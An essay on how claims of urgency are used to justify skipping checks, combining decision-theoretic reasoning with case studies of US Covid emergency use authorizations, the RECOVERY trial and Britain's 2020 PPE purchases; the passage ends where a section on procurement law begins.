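# Appeals to urgency and the bypassing of verification: cases, tests and institutional checks

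## When is it right to act before checking?

An urgency claim is a statement that delay would do enough harm to justify acting before a normal check is finished. For example, a plumber might say that the pipe will burst tonight, so there is no time for a second quote. Officials, companies and armies make the same kind of claim about medicines, contracts, software and weapons, and quite often they are right. But a plumber can say the same thing about a sound pipe to keep the customer from comparing prices.

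Verification is any check made before a decision takes effect, such as a trial, test, audit, competition or consultation. For example, a buyer might have a mechanic inspect a used car before paying for it. Strategic urgency is urgency that somebody exaggerates, creates or prolongs because it helps someone avoid a check, as when the car's seller invents a second buyer so that the first will skip the inspection. Reversibility is how quickly and fully people can undo a decision that proves wrong. A bad haircut is more reversible than a bad tattoo because hair grows back within months.

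Some safeguards apply only after a decision. A sunset clause ends a power or exemption on a set date unless somebody renews it, though legislatures do not always hold to the date. In a post-hoc review, an auditor, court, inquiry or legislature examines a decision after it has taken effect.

### Urgency and impatience

"Urgency", a 2009 article by the social theorist Jon Elster on the psychology of haste, centres on a distinction already in his 2007 book *Explaining Social Behavior*. The book defines impatience as a preference for early reward over later reward, and urgency as a preference for early action over later action. Taking a smaller payout today over a larger one next year shows impatience, while signing for the first flat on the list, when the move is in June either way, shows urgency.

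Impatience and urgency can be distinguished with a numerical example. A person who chooses a reward of 3 that arrives soon over a reward of 5 that arrives later is impatient. A person who acts today for a reward of 3, when acting later would bring a reward of 4 on the same date, shows urgency, because they give up a unit of reward just to have acted. In Elster's remaining case, acting later brings a reward of 6, but that reward also arrives later, so a person who takes the 3 may be impatient, urgent or both. Most public decisions resemble this last case. Acting early usually brings the benefit earlier, so an onlooker cannot easily tell how much of the haste has a reason behind it.

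In *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2021) points out that people also use "urgency" loosely in everyday speech to mean extreme impatience, such as the urge to pull a hand off a hot radiator. Ainslie suspects that urgency in the narrower sense is the strain of holding an action back by mental effort.

Urgency, in the narrow sense, directly affects whether people check before acting. A rational person gathers more evidence first if the decision is important enough and waiting would do little enough harm. When waiting would be too harmful, the same person acts at once, since a walker who stops to check whether the shape on the path is a stick or a snake may end up dead. Emotion makes people act just as quickly when waiting would have done little harm. Elster thinks this may be the most important way emotion interferes with rationality. The immediate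 result is a poorly informed belief rather than a biased one, though the two tend to go together because a person in a hurry also skips the evidence that would have corrected a bias. However, calm people tend to notice the direct drawbacks of a precaution and overlook those of doing nothing, and a sense of urgency can correct that.

A little time pressure can produce the effect. In an experiment that Elster describes, theology students had to walk to a nearby building and give a short talk. The experimenters told some of them that people were already waiting, and others that they had plenty of time. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, apparently in distress. Of the students in a hurry, 10% offered help, compared with 63% of the others. The hurried students could have stopped, as the 10% showed. Yet other people who tried to predict the result thought that the hurry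 would make no difference. So a person who wants others to look less carefully may only need to give them a tight schedule, without telling them anything false about the world.

Rules against haste are also weak protection when they make an exception for urgent matters and the people who feel the urgency decide whether it applies. *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* (Elster, 2015) describes the rules of procedure that the French Constituent Assembly adopted on 28 July 1789. Deputies could not discuss a proposal on the day it was made unless the matter was urgent and the assembly voted to go ahead. Legislative and constitutional proposals had to be discussed on three different days. One week later, on the night of 4 August, the deputies virtually abolished feudalism in a single sitting. On 16 April 1814, Norway's constitution-makers similarly adopted a proposal on the day it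 appeared, over objections that the rules they had passed four days earlier forbade this.

### When the urgency is real

None of this shows that urgency is only a feeling. In *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, the philosopher Elliot Porter (2024) distinguishes objective urgency from the sense of urgency, which may track it well or badly. A student whose exam has been postponed to next month has less urgent reasons to study, but still feels the pressure until they hear about the change.

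A deadline makes an action urgent only if there is an independent reason to take it. In a high-pressure sale, for example, even if the offer really does end at midnight, a customer who doesn't want the sofa has no reason to buy it.

Porter argues that urgent considerations close deliberation, so a person who keeps weighing things up in a truly urgent situation has already gone wrong, even if they eventually make the right choice. In one of Porter's examples, a patient has progressive nerve damage, and the doctor thinks a certain drug would halt it. The test to confirm this takes a day, and the drug needs four to ten days to work. Every day makes more of the damage irreversible, and the drug's side effects are milder than significant nerve damage would be. A doctor who insists on the test gets more certainty, but the patient could fairly complain that the doctor was putting a reputation ahead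 of the patient's legs.

If this is right, it explains why urgency claims are so useful to people who make them in bad faith. Anyone who accepts the claim also accepts that they should stop asking questions. People therefore have to check first whether the urgency is real, preferably by asking someone other than the claimant.

### Weighing the check against the wait

A simple comparison helps with that answer. Let p be the chance that the product (or contract, or law) is bad, s the chance that the check catches a bad one, and H the harm that a bad one does. Let B be the benefit lost per week when a good one waits, and w the number of weeks the check takes. Checking first prevents harm only if the product is bad and the check catches it, so on average it saves p × s × H. It costs something when the product is good and people have to wait for it, which comes to (1 − p) × B × w on average. Checking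 first is better when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × B × w

Suppose a product has a one in five chance of being bad (p = 0.2), a check catches four bad products in five (s = 0.8), a bad product does 1,000 in harm, and a good one brings a benefit of 50 a week. Checking prevents an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 160, and each week of delay loses an expected benefit of (1 − 0.2) × 50 = 40. If the check takes four weeks, the expected loss is also 160, so checking and going ahead are equally good. A one-week check is well worth making, because it prevents 160 in expected harm and loses only 40 in expected benefit.

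That assumes the quick check is as good as the slow one, which it may not be. But even if it catches only half of the bad products, it saves 100 at a cost of 40, while the thorough four-week check only breaks even. People who argue over whether to run the full check or none at all often overlook the best option, which is a quick check.

Reversibility affects H. If somebody monitors the product closely and can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, the harm might fall from 1,000 to 250. The left side is then 40, compared with 160 for a four-week check, so acting before that check is clearly better. A one-week check would break even. H stays at 1,000 unless the monitoring exists and someone has the power and the will to act on what it finds.

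The comparison makes checking look better than it is by assuming that the check never rejects a good product, although real checks do. If this one wrongly rejected one good product in twenty, and a good product would otherwise have brought benefits for a year, the break-even point would drop from four weeks to about a week and a half. The comparison also assumes that every week of delay does the same harm, which fits some kinds of urgency much better than others.

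Both sides of the inequality have more formal counterparts in decision theory. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the "expected cost of delayed action" as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action at some later time. Both values are based on the same evidence, so the measure includes the loss from waiting but not the benefit of anything a person might learn in the meantime. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) includes that benefit as "information gain", the expected improvement from choosing after new information arrives instead of before. Waiting is better when that gain exceeds the loss from delay. The paper also distinguishes actions that expire from actions that remain available at the next stage. This distinction is useful for questioning someone who claims urgency, because an option that will still be available next month does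 not have a deadline.

Acting and waiting are rarely the only choices. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI while the technology is still improving. In the model, a company can deploy now at a cost it cannot recover, wait and learn nothing about how the system would work in-house, or pay a limited sum for a pilot and then decide. The paper builds on an older result that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an investment it cannot undo and whose payoff is uncertain.

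Even so, waiting is not the safe default. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from watching one another, notes that whoever moves first gives everyone else free information. Each person therefore has a motive to let others go first, and the group can wait too long.

Porter would object to the arithmetic itself, arguing that certainty and working nerves have no common scale. This objection to the inequality is only half right, because the left side measures the harm a check prevents, not the value of certainty itself. But H and B can still be very different things, such as deaths and money, and the numbers then depend on a judgement that somebody ought to state openly.

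They also don't show who gets the benefit and who bears the harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) applies cost-of-delay reasoning to AI that would far exceed human abilities. He likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, counts only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. But patients who choose surgery take the risk for themselves, usually after someone has asked for their consent. In most public decisions, one group gets B and another suffers H, and the inequality gives the same result as if one group had both.

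### What a claimant can inflate or hide

Someone who wants to skip a check can make the case by changing just one of the five terms, without arguing against checking in general.

| Term | How a claimant can shade it |
|---|---|
| p, the chance that it is bad | Observe that nobody has found a fault, when nobody has looked |
| s, the chance that the check catches it | Dismiss the check as a formality that never finds anything |
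| H, the harm | Promise to fix problems later, without saying who will watch for them |
| B, the weekly benefit | Quote the best case, or count benefits that would arrive on the same date anyway |
| w, the weeks | Quote the longest version of the check, or include weeks the claimant has already wasted |

Small changes in the estimates can reverse the decision. With the original figures, a two-week check is worth making, at 160 against 80. If the claimant persuades everyone that p, the chance of a bad product, is one in ten instead of one in five, the figures become 80 against 90 and the check no longer seems worth making. But p is what the check was supposed to find out about. Estimates of B raise a similar difficulty, since the claimant is often the only party with the data.

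### Four sources of urgency

In a physical emergency, such as a flood, an infection or the nerve damage in Porter's example, the harm grows regardless of what anyone has decided or promised. Outsiders can often observe the harm directly, so such an emergency is hard to invent, though people can keep invoking it after it has ended. A real emergency is also no evidence that the proposed remedy works, as regulators found with the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in the Covid-19 pandemic.

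A deadline is different because delay does no harm until the date arrives, when everything may be lost, so there is time for any check that ends by the day before. The first thing to find out is who set the date and whether they could move it, since a claimant who sets a deadline and then cites it as a reason to hurry has created the urgency.

When the reason for urgency is a rival, the harm from delay depends on what the rival does, and outsiders usually know little about that. Even sincere claims of urgency can reinforce each other, because each competitor hurries in response to the other and can cite the other as proof of the need to hurry. A rival who goes first also reveals something about whether the product works, a benefit of waiting that competitors seldom mention.

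The last source of urgency is dependence on a system already in use. A company that finds a flaw in its payroll software on Thursday cannot easily switch it off when wages are due on Friday. Any decision to stop and check has to take into account the harm of interrupting the service. This urgency is real, but the people who appeal to it are very often the ones who put the system into use before anyone had checked it. Their argument also gets stronger the longer they delay the check, because dependence on the system grows.

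### Questions to ask of an urgency claim

Five questions follow from the comparison, and they apply to any of the four sources.

- Who gains from skipping the check? A gain does not make the claim false, since the plumber also earns money from pipes that really are about to burst. It is a reason to want the figures from someone else.
- What would the delay cost? An answer needs an amount per week and some account of where the amount comes from. "We cannot afford to wait" is not an estimate.
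- Does a shorter or smaller check exist? A one-week test, a pilot or a single outside reviewer may catch most of what the full procedure would.
- Can anyone reverse the decision, and how quickly? A promise to reverse it counts for little unless somebody is watching for the harm and has authority to stop it.
- Who looks afterwards? A reviewer needs records, independence from the people who decided, and a date. Without records in particular, a later inquiry may be unable to establish even whether the urgency was real.

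## Covid medicines, tests and vaccines under emergency authorization

Nobody may usually sell a medicine, vaccine or medical device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, licensed or cleared it. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) describes exceptions, including the emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets people use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose, during a declared emergency. The FDA issued hundreds of EUAs during the Covid-19 pandemic, including one for a malaria drug that turned out not to help hospital patients and others for vaccines that prevented about 95% of cases in their trials.

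The argument for authorizing a product early is that people die while they wait for full approval, which usually takes years. This was a serious argument in the spring of 2020, when about 30% of Covid patients in British hospitals were dying (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020) and doctors had no proven treatment. A drug that cut those deaths by a fifth would have saved about six lives in every hundred patients. But the argument assumes that the drug works and that a proper test would take too long, and both assumptions were wrong for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine.

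### How an EUA works

The power comes from a section of federal law, the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. The health secretary first has to declare that circumstances justify emergency use, usually because of a public health emergency, a military emergency or the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The emergency need not have happened yet, because a "significant potential" for one is enough. In July 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that US forces faced a military emergency or a significant potential for one, as ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (2026) records. (ASPR is the health department's office for emergency preparedness.)

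Once the secretary has made a declaration, the FDA can authorize individual products for a serious or life-threatening disease. The standard is much lower than for ordinary drug approval.

| | EUA | Ordinary approval |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective | Substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled trials, that the drug is effective |
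| Safety | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Adequate tests show that the drug is safe for its labelled use |
| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative exists | The maker need not show that alternatives are lacking |
| Duration | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes the authorization | Indefinite, unless the FDA withdraws it |

The key requirement for emergency authorization is that a product "may be effective". The FDA has to consider data from controlled trials only "if available", so a product can qualify without any. The agency can ask for more evidence, and it did so for the vaccines.

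When the FDA issues an EUA for an unapproved product, it must, as far as practicable, make sure patients know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its known risks and benefits are, how much is unknown, and that they may refuse it. It must also arrange for people to report side effects. However, it may, but need not, require anyone to collect data on how well the product works, and the law does not treat use under an EUA as a clinical trial. Millions of people could therefore take a product without anybody learning whether it helped them. This seems to be the system's worst weakness, and hydroxychloroquine came close to being a full example of it.

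The safeguards after the decision are also weak, and it is largely up to the FDA to notice its own mistakes. An EUA has no expiry date. The FDA must review it "periodically", but the law sets no interval. After a year, the agency must give the product's maker a written explanation of the obstacles to approval. The law leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court.

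Emergency use authorizations (EUAs) don't automatically end with the public health emergency, because the two have separate legal bases. The federal public health emergency for Covid-19 expired on 11 May 2023, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Two months earlier, the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, had amended the finding behind the Covid EUAs to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one. HHS's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023) explains that the change would keep the finding in force after the emergency ended, without anyone having to issue a new one. Becerra pointed out that the virus was still evolving and might escape the vaccines. That will remain true for as long as the virus circulates, so the amended finding had no natural end.

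### Hydroxychloroquine

Doctors have long used hydroxychloroquine and its close relative chloroquine against malaria, and hydroxychloroquine also against lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 28 March 2020 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency that develops and buys medicines for emergencies, asked the FDA to authorize both drugs for Covid. The FDA, also part of HHS, did so the same day. The authorization allowed hospitals to give drugs from the national stockpile to Covid patients who weighed at least 50 kg and could not take part in a clinical trial.

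The FDA had thin evidence in March, which it listed in its later memorandum explaining the revocation (FDA, 2020). Laboratory studies suggested that the drugs acted against the virus at doses people could safely take. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. In a French study, 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than a non-randomized comparison group. Several countries had put the drugs in their treatment guidelines, and doctors knew the side effects well from treating other diseases. The FDA also assumed that less virus would mean better health. This may have been enough to meet the "may be effective" standard, which is a low one.

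Politicians and television personalities also promoted the drug. The US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis investigated this promotion and reported in August 2022. On 18 March 2020 Alex Azar, then health secretary, asked the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to look into the drugs after a Fox News host had mentioned a manufacturer on air. President Donald Trump said on 19 March that hydroxychloroquine could be a "game changer", and two days later called for its immediate use. The television doctor Mehmet Oz emailed White House officials to promote the French results. Rick Bright, BARDA's director at the time, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had ordered a much wider release, and that the EUA was his own narrower compromise.

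PBS's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) noted that Democrats led the subcommittee, but the subcommittee relied heavily on the officials' own emails and on an interview with Hahn. Its best evidence of pressure on the FDA concerns the months after the revocation. Its evidence for March shows enthusiasm and lobbying at the highest level, but not quite an order to the agency.

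The "deaths while waiting" defence is weak here, because waiting would not have kept the drug from patients. Hydroxychloroquine was already on the market, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any condition. So many were prescribing it for Covid that supplies were running short for lupus patients and researchers, and the FDA mentioned these shortages when it described the circumstances of the EUA. Releasing the stockpile was a sensible response to a shortage, but the government's own publicity had partly caused the shortage, and therefore at least some of the urgency. According to the subcommittee, a director of the drug company Teva had written on 24 March of "heightened demand for chloroquines after the President's press conferences".

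The EUA directed health workers to report their patients' outcomes. By 22 May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million week-long courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities. By 26 May BARDA had outcome reports for 1,763 patients, about one for every 1,360 courses, and nobody knew how many of the other courses patients had taken. About 32% of the patients in the reports had died, but without a comparison group, that figure cannot show whether the drug helped, harmed or had no effect. The reports omitted the patient's sex in 42% of cases.

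Safety reports had the same problem. FDA staff found 109 cases of serious heart problems among people who had taken either drug for Covid, 25 of them fatal. But most of these patients were also taking another medicine that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the staff could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many people had taken the drugs.

On 15 June, after 79 days, the FDA revoked the EUA at BARDA's request. It cited a large British trial, which had just found no benefit, and a smaller trial with 150 patients, in which the drug did not clear the virus any faster. It also cited a mistake in the original reasoning. The laboratory studies had measured how much drug in the fluid around infected cells would stop the virus. The right comparison was with the free drug in a patient's blood, but the hopeful calculations had used the much higher total that builds up in the lungs.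 After correcting for this, FDA pharmacologists concluded that the authorized doses were unlikely to affect the virus, and that doses high enough to do so would be toxic. (The drugs might still have helped by calming the immune system, as the pharmacologists acknowledged.)

The pharmacologists made this correction without new patients, by re-examining publications that the FDA had relied on in March, and filed their review on 15 May. Later papers supported them, and errors are easy to see in hindsight, but a quick check before the decision, such as a few days of sceptical reading, might have caught the problem.

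The campaign for the drug continued after the FDA revoked its authorization. Hahn told the subcommittee that Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, put inappropriate pressure on the FDA to authorize it again. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer who worked for Navarro, drafted a new request and chose a Michigan hospital group, Henry Ford Health System, to submit it, which hid the White House's role. Hatfill also told Navarro that infections should start to fall 10 to 14 days after outpatients began treatment, and that this would be about when voting started. In March, someone could sincerely have believed there was no time to find out whether the drug worked. That question had a good answer by July, and the remaining urgency had a lot to do with the election. The FDA refused the request in August.

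### The RECOVERY trial

Researchers at the University of Oxford led the British trial, RECOVERY. The first patients entered its hydroxychloroquine comparison on 25 March 2020, three days before the FDA issued its EUA for the drug.

RECOVERY tested several treatments at once against the same usual care. At each of 176 hospitals, a computer assigned patients at random, with twice as many going to usual care as to any one drug. Staff filled in a single online form when a patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Doctors and patients knew which treatment the patient was getting. This can bias judgements about symptoms but is much less likely to bias a count of deaths.

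Horby and colleagues compared 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine with 3,155 on usual care. Within 28 days, 421 patients on the drug had died (27.0%), against 790 of the others (25.0%). The death rate was 1.09 times as high with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.23. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 3% reduction in deaths to a 23% increase, but not with the large benefit that people had hoped for. Patients on the drug also stayed in hospital longer, typically 16 days instead of 13. Among patients who were not on a ventilator at the start, 30.7% of those on the drug were later put on one or died, against 26.9% of those on usual care.

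An independent committee reviewed the accumulating data about every two weeks, while the researchers did not know the results. On 4 June, after a request from the British medicines regulator, the committee advised the trial's leaders to look at the hydroxychloroquine data. The leaders stopped enrolling patients in that part of the trial and published the preliminary result the next day, saying in a University of Oxford statement that it mattered for patients' care. The comparison had taken 72 days.

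Two weeks earlier, an urgent safety warning had nearly ended the trial. A paper in *The Lancet* by Mandeep Mehra and colleagues, based on a supposed international patient registry, reported more deaths among people who took hydroxychloroquine. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Horby and Landray (2020) reported in *Statement from the Chief Investigators* that RECOVERY's committee instead checked its own patients' data on a Saturday and found "no cogent reason to suspend recruitment". Mehra and colleagues retracted the paper early in June. An alarming claim can thus lead people to skip a check or to abandon one already under way. The committee could answer this claim within days because it already had good data.

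Martin Landray, one of the two leaders of the RECOVERY trial, moved quickly because he knew that Ebola researchers had lost their chance when outbreaks ended before their trials were ready. In *RECOVERY trial*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, he described writing the protocol on a Tuesday, submitting it for ethical approval that Friday and enrolling the first patient nine days after writing it. Britain's national health service and existing network of research staff, which the United States lacked, also helped. Still, by mid-June a blinded, placebo-controlled American trial sponsored by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had enrolled more than 400 of its planned 510 patients.

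RECOVERY also gives the best support for the claim that delay kills. On 16 June its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Knowlson, Torgerson and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated that this saved about 260 lives in British hospitals in the first month. Waiting for journal publication would have taken up most of that month, and the published figures were almost the same as those announced. Announcing the results before peer review was clearly right, since the more important check, the trial itself, was already complete.

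Knowlson and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the trial had recruited half of eligible patients instead of 15% or less. They estimated that the dexamethasone result would have been ready on 9 April and another 2,880 people would have survived. That estimate is probably too high, because the first patient joined on 19 March and the trial counted deaths at 28 days, which none of the patients would have reached by 9 April. Moving the result to the end of April would remove much of the epidemic's peak from the calculation. Their general point still holds, and it applies to EUAs, because a trial finishes sooner if more of the patients taking a drug are enrolled in it. The United States sent out 2.4 million courses and could learn almost nothing from the outcome reports, while Britain got an answer from fewer than 5,000 patients.

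*The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, published in 2025, reported a slightly more favourable result for the drug in high-risk people who were ill at home. Seven of 190 people on the drug and 6 of 194 on usual care were admitted to hospital or died, too few to rule out a real difference. People on the drug recovered in a median of seven days instead of nine, but they knew they were taking it. Even at face value, this is a modest benefit, and the EUA covered a different group of patients.

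### Antibody tests and convalescent plasma

Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020 the FDA told companies that they could sell these tests without an EUA if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and stated on the label that the FDA had not reviewed them. More than a hundred tests reached the market within weeks, and some were very inaccurate. On 4 May the FDA began requiring companies to apply for an EUA, generally within ten business days. Their tests had to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who had not been infected.

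Even these minimums allow many false positives when few people have had the virus. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had it. A test that just meets the standard correctly identifies 45 of them, but also gives a positive result to 5% of the other 950, or about 48 people. More than half of those who test positive have therefore never had Covid, and some of them may visit an elderly parent believing they are immune. The unreviewed tests could easily be less accurate.

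The case for early authorization is weakest for antibody tests, because no patient's treatment depended on one. Researchers wanted the tests to measure how far the virus had spread, and for that purpose a bad test is worse than a short wait for a good one. Delaying tests for current infection, by contrast, let infected people go on infecting others. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel conceded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March 2020 policy on antibody tests had been flawed. The FDA corrected the policy within seven weeks, but by then people had already acted on some of the results.

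Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an illness, and its antibodies might help people who are still ill. By August 2020 tens of thousands of Americans had received it through a Mayo Clinic programme that had no untreated comparison group. NIH officials thought the data too weak for an EUA. According to the House subcommittee, the NIH's director told Hahn that Trump had expressed "dismay" at possible roadblocks. On 22 August Trump publicly accused the FDA of stalling. The agency issued the EUA the next day, which was the day before the Republican National Convention began.

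At a hastily arranged press conference, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of every 100 Covid patients. The real figure was about five, and even that was uncertain. In the Mayo data, about 9% of patients who received plasma rich in antibodies had died within a week, compared with about 14% of those whose plasma had few. The difference between the two rates is about 35% of the higher one. Both groups received plasma, so the data could not show whether either kind was better than none. Hahn apologized publicly, without clearing it through the usual channels.

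The FDA could defend the EUA itself under the "may be effective" standard. The argument that patients could not wait is harder to accept, since so many were already getting plasma through the Mayo programme. The EUA mostly added official endorsement at a convenient moment. A few months later, the RECOVERY trial settled the main question of whether plasma reduced deaths. It assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days. The FDA then narrowed the EUA in stages, eventually to patients with weakened immune systems.

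### The vaccines

The vaccines were also developed very quickly, but their makers saved most of the time differently, by overlapping the stages of testing. Developers normally finish one stage, study the results and raise money before they begin the next. In 2020, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech put the early safety tests and the large final trial under a single protocol. The US government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as they came in. This mainly put money at risk, since the government and the companies would have had to throw away expensive doses if a vaccine had failed. The final check on patients' safety stayed in place.

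The large vaccine trials kept the features that the early evidence for hydroxychloroquine lacked. Tens of thousands of volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo at random, without knowing which, and independent committees watched for harm. In June 2020 the FDA said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. Outside experts would debate the results in public before the agency decided.

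In September the FDA wanted to require companies applying for an EUA to have followed at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. Serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and two months would also give some sign that protection did not fade at once. Pfizer's large trial had begun on 27 July and its two doses were three weeks apart, so the company could not meet the requirement until well into November, after the presidential election on 3 November.

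White House officials objected, particularly to the 60 days, and so did political appointees at HHS. On 23 September Trump called the rule "a political move" and said that the White House might not approve it. Hahn told the House subcommittee that any change to the guidance would have become public and reduced confidence in the vaccine. Stars and Stripes (2022) quoted Hahn as saying that he "totally supported the science" behind the guidance. The White House had the guidance for weeks without approving it. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard without White House approval, in briefing papers for its outside advisers. Later that day the president's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, called Hahn to say that the White House had approved the guidance.

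There was a reasonable case against the rule. Hundreds of Americans were dying of Covid every day that autumn, and the two-month median was somewhat arbitrary. A published comparison of the estimated deaths from waiting with the chance of finding a serious side effect in the second month would have deserved an answer. The objections Hahn described were instead about the timeline and whether the FDA could properly ask for so much data.

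The rule caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for an EUA on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up data. Its trial enrolled about 43,000 people. Among the participants counted for the main result, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had caught Covid, an efficacy of 95%. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, the numbers were 11 and 185, an efficacy of 94%. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

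So the rule delayed Pfizer's application by 11 days after its first results, or perhaps a little more if the company would otherwise have looked at its data sooner. That delay surely led to some deaths. But the factories kept working in the meantime, and the first week's shipment was only about 3 million doses, so much of the benefit was delayed by less than 11 days. The delay also has to be weighed against the risk to public trust. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would get a vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September. A vaccine that seemed to arrive on the president's schedule could have pushed it lower, and an earlier vaccine doesn't help people who refuse it. There is a stronger case that the FDA took too long to decide on Pfizer's application, which took three weeks. British regulators authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before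 the FDA did.

Longer follow-up would not have found the rarest harms, because the trials had too few people. If none of about 22,000 vaccinated volunteers has a certain reaction, researchers can conclude only that it probably affects fewer than 1 in 7,000 people, using a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of volunteers. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that mostly affected young men after the second dose, was detected in 2021, when millions had received the vaccines. That April, US officials paused a different vaccine, Johnson & Johnson's, after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among nearly 7 million recipients. They resumed its use ten days later with a warning. The reporting system for hydroxychloroquine had not provided comparable monitoring.

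Early authorization made it harder to learn how long the vaccines' protection lasted. Once the vaccines were available, the companies offered them to volunteers in the placebo groups, and so lost the comparison that could have shown this most clearly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Vaccines and therapeutics (Module 4) Report* (2026) is the fullest official review of these decisions in Britain. It covers how Britain developed and distributed vaccines and how it treated patients with old and new medicines. It appeared on 16 April 2026, more than five years after the first British vaccination. A review this late can help to prepare for the next pandemic, but only the trials and monitoring could limit the harm from a mistake while patients were still at risk.

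### The end of the Covid authorizations

Pfizer's vaccine received ordinary approval for people aged 16 and over in August 2021, and Moderna's received it for adults in early 2022. EUAs still covered other age groups and updated doses until 27 August 2025, when the FDA revoked those for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) gives two main reasons: approved vaccines now existed for many of the same people, and widespread immunity had made severe illness less common. The FDA acted under a clause about protecting "public health or safety", but said it had not based the decision on safety concerns.

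The same day, the FDA approved updated vaccines for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at higher risk. Healthy younger people no longer had a vaccine that the agency had approved or authorized for them, though doctors could still prescribe one. In a post quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented the change as fulfilling promises that included ending vaccine mandates and the Covid emergency. Politics may therefore have influenced the end of an emergency measure as well as its beginning, though the legal test for revocation is loose enough that an outsider cannot easily tell how much.

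The declarations behind the remaining EUAs lasted longer. On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified them, partly because people relied less on emergency products, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026) reports that the declarations for tests, respirators and other devices end on 26 December 2026, almost seven years after the first was made. The one for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027, more than four years after the public health emergency expired. The long notice gives makers time to seek ordinary approval, which some still need. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists the antiviral Paxlovid as approved for certain adults but available to adolescents only under an EUA.

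## Britain's emergency purchases of protective equipment

In the spring of 2020 the British government bought billions of masks, gowns, gloves and other personal protective equipment (PPE) without competition between suppliers. This case is harder to judge than hydroxychloroquine, because the shortage was real and the equipment was needed at once. But the government also put offers that came through ministers and senior officials in a faster queue, and the shortage was a much weaker reason for doing that.

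The fullest account is *Module 5 Report* (2026) by Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. She reports that the British government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

### The shortage

Britain had a pandemic stockpile, but planners had designed it for a 15-week wave of influenza and for hospitals only. Covid lasted longer, spread from people without symptoms and reached care homes. Much of the stock was also missing or out of date. In October 2019 England held 22% of its target for aprons and 24% for gloves. Of the 3.8 million masks in England in January 2020, officials expected only about a third to be usable by April. There were almost no gowns. In June 2019 an expert committee had recommended buying 20 million, but the board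 responsible did not discuss this until October, and the purchase began only in February 2020.

On 19 March 2020 the Cabinet Office calculated that England would run out of aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks. In April Scotland's health service had less than a day's supply of long-sleeved gowns. Contracts with regular suppliers had failed because China was keeping more of its output and other governments were restricting exports. Export prices for some types of Chinese PPE rose by between 32% and 1,252%. A member of the Royal College of Nursing described colleagues making protective clothing out of bin bags. Andy Wood, who led a central buying team, recalled being told on 21 March to "buy as much PPE as we possibly could because people were dying".

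This was a physical emergency, made worse by rival buyers who would take any consignment that Britain hesitated over. The government had caused some of the urgency, since it could have bought the gowns calmly in the summer of 2019. That failure did not justify buying slowly in March 2020, when some nurses were wearing bin bags, but the planners as well as the buyers should be held responsible for the extra cost of buying in a panic.

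### What the law allowed

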